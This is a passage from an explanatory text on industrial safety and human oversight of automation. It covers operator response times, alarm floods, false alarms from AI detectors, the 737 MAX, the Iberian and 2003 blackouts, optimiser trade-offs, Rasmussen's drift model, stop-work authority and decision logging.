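One acceptable margin between the time available and the time required is the longest time needed to recover from any single credible error. If the margin is small, for example under thirty minutes, NRC staff look more closely and the preliminary check must use at least two methods. If the action still can't pass, the owner should consider automating it. Many industries expect an operator to rescue a process within minutes or seconds, which would call for close scrutiny by this measure.

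Plant owners can misjudge whether operators have enough time to act. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling system from a storage tank to recirculated water after certain leaks, which took more than ten manual actions. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the owner changed the procedure so that operators had 11.3 minutes after a small leak. The owner had too little evidence that they could finish in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews' test times did not include the extra steps, and the owner's analysis left out plausible mistakes.

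At Prairie Island in Minnesota, an emergency water intake turned out to be too small for the flow needed after an earthquake. The owner planned for operators to shut off less important equipment. They would have time to do this only if a canal that was not designed to withstand earthquakes still held water after one, and the owner assumed it would for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action.

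The review plan also describes a fire at a plant whose fire brigade leader had just gone for a drug test. The brigade worked without a leader for about thirty minutes. He stayed at the test because earlier messages had stressed that anyone who failed to finish in time would count as unfit for duty. A calculation of how fast he could reach the fire would not have included this delay.

### Alarms and alarm floods

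Operators cannot watch every measurement in a plant, so they usually learn from an alarm that their time to respond has started. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm standard, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A message that needs no response should go elsewhere, such as to a log, because it takes attention the operator may need for the next alarm.

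EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, gives benchmarks for the average load on one operator in steady running:

| Average alarm rate | Judgement in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

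ISA-18.2 uses similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. These are rules of thumb from industrial experience. Both documents treat bursts separately because an average can hide them. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. ISA-18.2 gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as the usual threshold, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

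The threshold makes sense as a time budget. If an average alarm takes two minutes to understand and deal with, ten alarms bring twenty minutes of work in ten minutes. Some of them will wait, and the operator can't tell which ones can safely wait without looking at them first. The furnace alarm in the earlier example would keep the operator occupied for seven minutes after they noticed it. (Requests from many separate machines can form the same kind of queue.)

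On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators struggled for about five hours to keep production units under control. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. Eventually about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe in the flare system and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

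HSE found that two operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes, more than twelve times the threshold for an alarm flood. The alarms were also poorly prioritised. Even if the two operators had split the alarms equally, one who spent five seconds reading each would have fallen behind and had no time to act on any.

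The operators at Milford Haven had hours before the alarm flood began. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, as problems. An overview comparing what entered the vessel with what left it could have revealed the closed valve while there was still plenty of time to act. Fewer alarms in the final minutes would have helped, but by then the operators had used most of the available time acting on a wrong understanding of the plant.

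### When most alarms from a good detector are false

Machine-learning software can warn operators earlier by finding patterns that a limit on one measurement would miss. It can also produce many false alarms and still score well on accuracy, because dangerous faults are rare.

Suppose an AI detector checks a machine at regular intervals, and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The detector catches 99 per cent of faults. It also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where the machine is healthy. In 100,000 checks:

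- 100 involve a fault, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 99,900 involve a healthy machine, and the detector raises 999 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09, or about 9 per cent.

Catching the one missing fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real, since 100 among 1,099 is still about 9 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to about half. A buyer who asks a vendor only what share of faults the software detects will not learn the false-alarm rate, which affects the operator's workload more. In practice, successive checks are not independent, and one faulty sensor may cause a long string of false alarms, so an owner needs to count alarms on the actual plant.

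If it checked every five minutes, this detector would give about three false alarms a day and a real one every three or four days. That rate is well within the EEMUA benchmarks, so a plant could pass an audit of its alarm load even though ten out of eleven alarms from this detector are false.

An operator learns this quickly and has good reason to respond less. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms roughly as often as those alarms were true. If the operator did the same here and couldn't tell real alarms from false ones, they would act on about 9 per cent of both. Even if the detector caught 99 faults in 100, the operator would then act on only about nine of them.

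Experienced staff with other information may do better than that. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres, where almost half of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were neither slower nor less likely to respond to true ones. They could see the aircraft on their own displays, and often dealt with a conflict before the alert came. Just over half of their alerts were also true, compared with 9 per cent of the detector's. Both findings make sense if the danger lies mainly in alarms that the operator can't check quickly. A vibration alarm is therefore more useful when it comes with the raw signal and a recording of last week's signal. Complacency, in which operators check a system less because it has worked well, is a separate problem.

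### The seconds allowed to 737 MAX pilots

Aircraft certification also assumes that pilots will take corrective action, sometimes within seconds. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It used a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about nine seconds. It could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it with the electric trim switches.

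Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement and counter it, first with the controls and then, if needed, by following a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. It assumed they would react in about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

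The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses in a September 2019 report. Boeing had tested those responses in a simulator by reproducing the stabiliser movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the failure also made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots were close to the ground and had to decide which problem to deal with first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

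The omission resembles the one at Salem, where the simulator could not reproduce the failure that made the manual action hard. Both tests measured how quickly people could respond to an isolated problem. The NTSB recommended that the FAA have manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce, and that it develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

The pilots could arguably have recovered. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, met the same fault in the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. In the NRC's terms, this showed that the recovery was feasible, but certification needed it to be reliable for ordinary crews of two with all the warnings sounding.

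### Where people had time in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel chaired by specialists from two unaffected grid companies. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or rapidly reduced their output. The time people had to act varied widely during the event.

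The longest period for action came before the day of the blackout. High voltage was a known problem on the Spanish grid, and planners choose in advance which power stations will be running to help control it. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the president of Spain's electricity companies' association accused the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, of ignoring repeated earlier alerts. She also said it had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, meaning power stations whose spinning machines can help steady the voltage. Her members own power stations whose conduct is also in dispute, so her allocation of blame should be treated with caution. Still, if there were warnings, people had days or months to act on them.

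Operators then had about half an hour in which they could act. Power and voltage began to oscillate shortly after noon and again at 12:19. Control-room staff reduced exports and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage. According to the Spanish government's inquiry of June 2025, the operator called for another conventional power station in the south at about 12:26, but it could not be ready until about 14:00. The staff had noticed the problem, diagnosed it and decided what to do before the grid collapsed, but the collapse came about seven minutes after the call, too soon for the station to help.

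The last stage was too fast for operators to control. The first generators tripped at 12:32, and Digital Substation reports that the cascade lasted approximately 90 seconds. As voltage rose, protective devices disconnected generators, which raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. Spanish control-room staff manually switched the shunt reactors that lower voltage, and many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not adjust to the voltage. In 90 seconds, an operator might notice the rise and perhaps find the right reactor, but could not diagnose the cascade, choose a response for a whole country and wait for it to take effect.

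At that point, protection therefore depended on automatic voltage control, which was inadequate. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's findings that ineffective voltage control within Spain was the key phenomenon and that much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept the system synchronised. Operators could not have managed even a slightly slower collapse. In the North American blackout of 2003, by contrast, operators had more than an hour but lacked working alarms.

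After the collapse, people had time again. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, as staff restarted power stations and rejoined sections of the grid step by step. Machines cannot do this alone. The weakness at this stage was preparation. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested, and called on the grid operator to exercise greater control over the power stations responsible for restoring the supply. By the NRC's standard, nobody had shown beforehand that the full manual restoration was reliable.

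### Whether better displays and explanations solve the problem

Designers often reply that operators would cope if the system gave better explanations, and some evidence supports them. Abbas, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*, tested an AI assistant and an improved display in a simulated chemical plant with 47 participants. In the scenarios tested, the support reduced perceived workload and increased situation awareness, which is the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. This suggests that such support could help during plant upsets with many alarms, as at Milford Haven. The study used prepared scenarios in a simulator, so it is weaker evidence about faults that the assistant's designers did not foresee.

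In the furnace example, a second flow meter and a screen comparing the two readings would mean that a colleague didn't have to walk to the pump. If diagnosis then took one minute instead of five, the whole response would take eight minutes, and the operator could save the furnace with two minutes to spare. Most of that gain comes from the new measurement, since without it the screen could only show the same doubtful reading. The margin would still be thin, because doubling the operator's own five minutes to allow for a bad day would bring the total to thirteen, too long to save the furnace.

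Digital displays can slow operators down as well as save them time. According to the NRC review plan, to "start pump A" on a screen an operator may have to find the right display, locate the pump, check that it is the right one, confirm that conditions allow it to start, open its controls, enter the command and verify that the pump is running. The plan also warns that the response times in ANSI/ANS-58.8 came from tests on analogue controls and may not be accurate for newer ones. An owner who replaces a panel of switches with screens has to time the crews again, even if everyone prefers the screens.

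An operator also needs time to read an explanation and judge whether it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Their participants judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions, so the result may not fully apply to trained operators who know their plant. But an operator with a minute to decide has less opportunity to question a plausible explanation than someone at a desk with a review. If the optimiser attributes a falling flow to a faulty meter when the pump is failing, a clear explanation could persuade the operator to leave the fuel on. Showing the second meter's reading beside the explanation would give the operator a quick way to check it.

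## The operator as arbiter between production, safety and other goals

An operator with enough time and information may still face a hard choice, because a plant has several goals. A refinery's owner wants to keep output high, avoid injuries, make the furnace tubes last, keep emissions within the permit and supply customers without interruption. On most days one set point serves all these goals tolerably well. When they conflict, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. An optimiser makes this trade-off every time it runs, using numbers that people chose earlier.

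### How an optimiser combines several goals

An optimiser needs a single score for each set point to rank them. Engineers therefore turn some goals into constraints, which are limits the software may not cross whatever the gain, and combine the rest in a weighted sum. The weights set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another.

Suppose the furnace heats 200 tonnes of crude oil an hour to 360 °C, with its tube walls at 500 °C. Heating more oil to the same temperature takes more fuel, so each extra tonne an hour makes the walls one degree hotter. Hot metal under pressure slowly stretches and eventually cracks, and it does so faster as the temperature rises. The engineers have set a limit of 540 °C. If x is the number of extra tonnes an hour, and each one earns $50, the score in dollars an hour could be

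score = 50x − wx²

The first part is the income from the extra oil, and the second is the wear on the tubes, weighted by w. The score is highest at x = 25/w, where the income from one more tonne would only equal the weighted wear it caused.

A production manager who expects to replace the tubes next year might set w at 1, while a maintenance manager who needs them to last another five years might set it at 2.5.

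| Throughput (tonnes an hour) | Tube wall | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 °C | 0 | 0 |
| 210 | 510 °C | 400 | **250** |
| 225 | 525 °C | **625** | −312.5 |
| 240 | 540 °C | 400 | −2,000 |

The best set point is 225 tonnes an hour with the production manager's weight and 210 with the maintenance manager's. Under the maintenance manager's weight, running at 225 is worse than processing no extra oil. The physics, prices and temperature limit are the same in both cases, and the optimiser has calculated correctly both times. The managers disagree about how long the tubes should last, but an operator who sees only "optimum: 225" on a screen can't tell that they disagree. If someone lowered w to 0.5, the formula would give 250 tonnes an hour and a wall temperature of 550 °C. The constraint would then hold the furnace at the 540 °C limit, with no margin left.

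The score has no term for the burners' nitrogen oxide emissions, which tend to increase with firing. Its wear term is based on tubes in good condition, although the last inspection found a bulge in one. It also leaves out the scaffolders working beside the furnace this afternoon and the fact that the refinery's other furnace is out of service, so a burst tube this week would cut off an airport's fuel.

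In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this translation of human aims into a formula "goal encoding" and describe three ways it goes wrong. The formula can omit a goal, as with the nitrogen oxides. It can use a poor proxy, such as wall temperature in place of the condition of the tubes. Or it can lose the context, as with the second furnace. They recommend that companies state trade-offs explicitly, turn safety and legal requirements into hard constraints, and review the objectives as conditions change. Their framework is conceptual, and they illustrate it with past failures but do not test whether plants that follow it do better.

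Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that if there are too many hard constraints, no solution may satisfy them all. Suppose engineers respond to the bulge by lowering the temperature limit to 510 °C, which allows at most 210 tonnes an hour, while a supply contract requires 215. No set point meets both requirements. The software can either report that there is no solution or relax one of the limits, and a person must decide in advance which it does.

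### Whether the operator should make the choice

One argument for leaving the remaining choice to a person is that the owner fixes the weights long before anyone knows about the bulge or the scaffolders. The operator knows about both, and can lower the throughput for an afternoon without redesigning the score. *Behind Human Error* (1994), by the human-factors researcher David Woods and colleagues, treats this kind of judgment as part of expertise, since skilled people find ways to satisfy several interacting goals well enough. An anaesthetist, for instance, may notice a hint of a heart problem before an operation. Further tests would protect the patient but delay surgery, cost money and annoy the surgeons, and they often find nothing. A general weighting of safety against cost does not settle whether to test this particular patient.

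The argument against leaving the choice to operators is that people should settle it during design, openly and with time to think. Four shifts of operators will weigh tube life against output in four different ways. An operator at three in the morning is tired, perhaps alone, and aware of how managers will read the production figures. The neighbours who breathe the emissions have no say in the operator's decision, though they might have one in a permit hearing. Designers can also remove some conflicts. *Behind Human Error* describes aircraft that are de-iced and then wait in a queue for take-off while the fluid loses its effect. The pilot must either risk ice or go back for more fluid and lose the place in the queue. The airport's layout creates that dilemma, and de-icing aircraft close to the runway would help more than urging pilots to be careful.

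This argument is strong for conflicts that designers can foresee, but it depends on the company settling them openly. According to *Behind Human Error*, many organisations, particularly in regulated industries, find it difficult to admit that they trade safety against other goals. Staff then learn of the trade-off through hints about what managers really want. In the book's example, the US Navy ended the career of the captain of the USS Stark after the frigate failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft in 1987. It did not punish the captain of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy had no written policy that commanders should fire sooner when in doubt, but they could easily draw that conclusion from the two cases.

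The owner could reasonably settle and publish the foreseeable trade-offs, while the operator deals with what the score leaves out. The operator can have more authority to slow production than to increase it. At the furnace, the operator could reduce throughput at any time without asking, but would need an engineer's agreement to raise it above the optimiser's figure. A tired operator at night would then only have to recognise a reason for caution, without calculating the value of tube life. The company loses some output to unnecessary caution, but it can estimate that loss and decide to accept it.

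A mandate to favour safety over production is less useful when both choices endanger people. A grid operator who cuts off a district to save the rest of the network may stop lifts, traffic lights and home medical equipment. Because neither choice is clearly the cautious one, the owner has to decide beforehand which circuits to disconnect first.

### How a plant drifts towards the safety boundary

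A sensible trade-off can also shift over the years without anyone choosing the result. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this with a model that has become standard in the field. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the boundary of "functionally acceptable performance", beyond which people lose control of the process and may have an accident.

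People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers reward the cheaper variations, and workers discover which take less effort. Both pressures push work away from bankruptcy and overload, and therefore towards the boundary of safe operation.

Layers of protection make the drift hard to notice. If a technician leaves one alarm bypassed, nothing visible happens, because the other layers still work. Whether the bypass is safe also depends on which defences other people, possibly in other departments, have already weakened. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. People responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the ship's operation had each tried to save time or money in their own area, and were unlikely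 to see the combined effect.

An optimiser could make this drift more precise. Suppose a year without a burst tube encourages managers to lower w from 2.5 to 2, then to 1.5, then to 1. The tube wall temperature rises from 510 °C to 512.5 °C, then to about 517 °C, then to 525 °C. Each step looks small, but the software applies it on every shift, including those when a cautious operator would have held back. However, a weight in a settings file is easier to audit than a habit, provided someone compares it with the previous year's value.

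Rasmussen considers three remedies. Widening the safety margin tends to fail because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He thinks the most promising remedy is to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it and let them practise handling it. Working close to a known boundary may be safer than having a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably. For the furnace, a screen could show how many months of tube life remain and how many the proposed set point would use.

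Rasmussen supported the model with court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the explosion at Flixborough in England. All of these cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often companies notice the drift and reverse it. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift under pressure for better performance. This shows that his assumptions produce the drift he predicted, but because the simulation is built on those assumptions, it is little evidence about how real plants behave.

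Surveys of Norwegian offshore workers suggest that the pressure can also ease. In *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports how far workers agree that production in practice comes before health, safety and the environment. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the average was 2.31 in 2013, 2.70 in 2017 and 2.42 in 2025. Workers who had been through a reorganisation that greatly affected their jobs scored 2.34 on a group of questions about conflicting goals, against 1.82 for those who had been through none. This is consistent with Rasmussen's account of cost pressure, although unhappiness about a reorganisation could also affect the answers. Havtil received 6,349 responses, a response rate of about 26 per cent.

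The regulator's other figures are harder to interpret. The number of near misses that could have become major accidents has been stable since 2013, and an index that weights them by severity has improved. Havtil also found that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and that more than 40 per cent of workers thought poor maintenance had reduced safety. The industry may have enough protection to stay safe despite the backlog. But Rasmussen's model predicts that defences will weaken for some time before accident figures get worse, so the good figures alone don't show whether it does.

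### Responsibility without authority

An operator who notices the drift may be unable to do much about it. Woods and colleagues call this a responsibility-authority double bind, in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think it requires.

*Behind Human Error* recounts Larry Hirschhorn's study of an American nuclear plant whose managers, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Staff were at fault if a job went wrong, whether they had departed from the procedure or followed a bad one. They could ask for a procedure to be changed, but the process was slow. They developed a hidden way of working, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The official rules no longer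 described how people ran the plant, so managers who relied on them had a false picture of its risks.

Advice from a machine can create the same bind. If the optimiser proposes 225 tonnes an hour, the operator may formally be free to refuse, but refusing a sound proposal loses the company money. If the operator accepts and a tube bursts, people will ask why nobody questioned the proposal. An operator who rightly distrusts the proposal but chooses a poor alternative is also at fault, and each of these judgements looks obvious once the outcome is known.

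According to the book, the limited research on separating responsibility from authority consistently finds that the split makes it harder for an organisation to handle surprises. One study examined an early expert system that diagnosed faults by asking a person for data. The program controlled the reasoning while the person remained responsible for the result, and the combination worked poorly when a case departed from the expected pattern. Current software is far more advanced, but the same arrangement exists wherever a company asks operators to supply readings and carry out recommendations yet still holds them responsible for the diagnosis.

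Charles Billings, a NASA researcher on aviation automation whom the book cites, concluded that people who remain responsible for safe operation must "retain effective authority". Authority is not effective if a person has it on paper but does not use it.

### The platforms that kept pumping towards Piper Alpha

At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The disaster killed 167 people. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, kept producing oil after the first explosion, Claymore for roughly an hour. Their oil entered a pipeline system they shared with Piper Alpha. This kept the pressure up and probably forced oil back towards the burning platform.

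According to Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, the manager of Claymore had the authority to shut down his own platform, although many retellings say he had no permission to stop. A colleague urged him to shut down, but he was reluctant and tried to consult the company onshore. Cullen criticised the managers on both platforms for not stopping sooner, and found that they were poorly prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own.

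Stopping was certain to reduce Claymore's recorded production, while the benefit depended on conditions aboard another platform that could no longer be reached by radio. A manager in that position needs more than a general power to shut down. A rule requiring Claymore to stop whenever a connected platform reported a fire and then lost radio contact would have settled the trade-off in advance, and nobody would have had to defend the lost production.

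Stopping production earlier might not have saved Piper Alpha. The gas pipeline from Tartan burst about twenty minutes after the first explosion, and the large pipelines held enough gas to burn for hours even with no more coming in. Cullen's criticism still holds, because neither manager could have known that evening that stopping would make little difference.

### Laws that protect the person who stops

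In some industries, the law protects the arbiter's authority, so it doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The main examples differ in whom they protect and how much authority they give that person.

| Who decides | Legal text | Key words | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's master | SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, chapter V, regulation 34-1 | Owners, charterers and others "shall not prevent or restrict the master" | The master judges the decision necessary for safety of life or the marine environment |
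| Pilot in command | US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3 | "the final authority as to, the operation of that aircraft" | To break a flight rule, an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action |
| Owner of a nuclear reactor | US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | "reasonable action that departs from a license condition" | Protecting the public requires it immediately, and no adequate permitted action is apparent |
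| Grid operator | EOP-003-1, a former standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | "shall shed customer load rather than risk an uncontrolled failure" | Other remedies have not been enough |

The SOLAS rule is aimed at commercial pressure, so it names the charterer, who pays for the voyage and may want the ship to arrive on time. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code also requires the shipping company's safety management system to establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution. A company could hardly avoid these rules by sending its wishes through route-planning software, since SOLAS also covers "any other person" who might restrict the master.

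The American pilot's power is broader in one respect, because it covers the operation of the aircraft at all times. The permission to break rules is narrower, since it applies only in an emergency and only as far as the emergency requires, and the FAA can demand a written report afterwards.

The nuclear rule is the most restrictive of the four. It gives the power to the licensee, normally the company, but paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand. The company must also notify the NRC, normally within an hour. Specialists work out a reactor's detailed operating limits in advance, which is a good reason to make departures rare, but the regulator accepted that those limits could be wrong in an unforeseen emergency.

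NERC's standard went further by giving operators a duty to cut off customers. An operator who merely has the power to do so must explain why customers lost their electricity, whereas one with a duty must explain a failure to act, which shifts some of the pressure towards the safer choice. An early mandatory version of another NERC standard, TOP-001, gave transmission operators "clear decision-making authority to take whatever actions are needed" to keep their area reliable. NERC has since revised both requirements, and EOP-011 now requires grid companies to have emergency plans that include manual load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers).

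None of these texts guarantees that the person will recognise when to act. They also can't stop a company from quietly promoting masters who arrive on time over those who don't.

### The load nobody shed in August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force published its final report in April 2004. Most of the report's account of the first two hours concerns one company, FirstEnergy.

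At 14:14, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed without alerting anyone, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Other grid companies and a nuclear plant called about unusual readings. Without alarms to support these reports, the operators were slow to accept that the trouble was on their own system.

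The task force estimated that disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the cascade, if FirstEnergy had done it before another major line failed just before 16:06. The blackout eventually interrupted about 61,800 megawatts:

1,500 / 61,800 ≈ 2.4 per cent.

Cutting power to a small part of Ohio could have kept it on for more than twenty times as many people, if demand was spread roughly evenly. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to make that cut in the area, and its operators did not try to make it by hand.

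The operators had authority over their own network and about an hour to use it, but they did not know there was anything to decide. More legal power would have changed nothing at 15:30, when they still thought the grid was stable. An alarm system that regularly sends a test signal, and warns the operators when the signal stops, would have helped much more.

Even with better information, the operators would have faced an unpleasant choice. At 15:45, they would have had to black out hundreds of thousands of people to prevent a wider blackout that had not yet happened. If it worked, the public would have seen only the local blackout. The task force recognised this problem, and its eighth recommendation was to "shield operators who initiate load shedding pursuant to approved guidelines" from liability and retaliation. Operators who ignored the guidelines would not be protected, which addresses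 the concern that the protection would excuse carelessness.

### How often workers use the authority to stop

Many industrial companies give everyone on site a version of this power, called stop-work authority, which is the right to halt a task that looks dangerous without permission and without punishment. California's refinery rules, as a county official described them at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Human Factors of Process Safety and Worker Empowerment* (2018), let any employee refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury, and recommend shutting down a unit. The qualified operator in charge of the unit must have the authority to shut it down, partly or completely. Employees can report hazards anonymously, and the owner must answer a written report within thirty days.

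Workers often don't use their right to stop unsafe work. In 2010, the RAD Group, a training consultancy, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, with a focus on oil and gas. By their own account, they intervened in 39 per cent of the unsafe operations they saw, and about a fifth of those attempts failed, so they stopped roughly 31 unsafe operations in every 100. The most common reasons for staying silent were that the other person would become defensive or angry, and that speaking up would make no difference. Pressure from the company was not a main reason. The consultancy sells training in how to hold such conversations, so it had an interest in finding that workers lacked the skill to speak up more than the freedom to do so.

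Other surveys do find pressure. Australian Unions' *Health and safety in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2026) reports that one in four offshore workers felt pressure from management not to report safety issues. Unions have an interest in this result too, and reporting an issue is different from stopping a job. At the National Academies workshop, one speaker said that workers in the Gulf of Mexico tended not to question authority and called them "very compliant". The Norwegian workers were more favourable, and one of their best scores, 1.56, was for the statement that colleagues would stop them if they worked unsafely. They were less positive, at 2.29, about how comfortable they felt pointing out that someone had broken a rule, so people may well overestimate how readily their colleagues would step in.

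Companies sometimes count stoppages as a sign of success. The trade magazine article *Stop-work authority*, in Safety+Health, quotes a manager whose company averages about 30 a year and rewards good use of the authority with tokens and praise. That number means little without knowing how many jobs should have been stopped, because it could reflect an alert workforce or a few brave workers while many others stay silent.

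Studies of how crews work have found that courage explains only part of the difference. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and concluded that stopping depended on social, technical and procedural conditions as well as individual willingness. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, observed crews at a water utility and found that they stopped work frequently, usually by handing the job to another crew. The crews saw this as finding the best way to get the job done, perhaps with a team that had more suitable equipment, rather than as a safety decision. Written procedures rarely led to a stop, because the next crew would have faced the same requirement under the same conditions.

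Havinga and colleagues therefore recommend giving workers other ways to complete the job that they can arrange themselves. In the one organisation they studied, another crew was often available. A refinery can't hand its furnace to someone else, but it can give the operator an option between obeying the optimiser and shutting down. For example, a button could hold throughput at 200 tonnes an hour for one shift, which would keep the airport supplied, and schedule an engineer to inspect the tubes in the morning. These studies concern people stopping physical work, and operators may behave differently when they overrule software. But if an operator can take a modest, reversible step, being wrong does less harm, so there is less reason to wait for certainty.

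## Traceability and responsibility for decisions

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what an automated system did, what its operator saw and did, and who was responsible. It matters because the people who later judge a decision, such as an operator's refusal of an optimiser's proposal, did not witness it. An engineer may want to know whether the software needs fixing. After an accident, an investigator or a court may want to know who was at fault. Good records can establish most of what happened, but responsibility also depends on what people understood and what they had the power to change.

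### What a decision record has to hold

Suppose the refinery furnace has two thermometers at its outlet, A and B, and the optimiser uses only A. During a night shift it proposes raising the outlet temperature from 360 to 364 °C, and the operator overrides it. A complete log entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Thermometer A: 360 °C. Thermometer B: 366 °C. Oil flow: 200 tonnes an hour | Whether the software had bad data or drew a bad conclusion from good data |
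| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, installed on 2 March. Tube-wear weight: 1 | Whether an update or a changed weight produced the proposal |
| Recommendation and stated confidence | Raise the set point from 360 to 364 °C. Confidence: 93 per cent | What the operator refused, and whether the software signalled any doubt |
| Operator's screen | Proposal page, showing A only. Operator opened the page showing B at 03:13:05 | Whether the operator could see that the thermometers disagreed |
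| Response | Proposal rejected. Set point lowered to 355 °C | Whether the operator refused the proposal, changed it or let it lapse |
| Time | Proposal appeared at 03:12:10. Response at 03:14:40 | How long the operator took, and whether an alarm came before or after the decision |
| Reason | "B is 6 degrees above A. A may have drifted." | Whether the operator had found a fault or misread the screen |
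| Authority | Shift operator, under the rule that allows any reduction without consent | Whether the operator could act alone, or was following someone's instruction |

If thermometer B is right, the furnace was already at 366 °C and the proposal would have raised it to about 370 °C. An investigator who had only A's reading and the set points would see an operator cutting the temperature for no apparent reason.

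Engineers can use the model version and the inputs to rerun the calculation and check that it gives the same answer. This may not work with a large language model. As CISA and ASD's ACSC note in their guidance on AI in operational technology, engineers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different responses. The log therefore has to store the recommendation itself.

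The stated confidence is only the software's own estimate. Here, the 93 per cent does not account for a drifting thermometer, because the optimiser treated A's reading as correct. Confidence figures become more useful over hundreds of entries, because the owner can then check whether proposals with 90 per cent confidence are sound about nine times in ten.

The agencies also advise owners to log the AI under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines. If an optimiser sends its set points through the operator's account, the log will show the operator making changes that the operator may never have seen.

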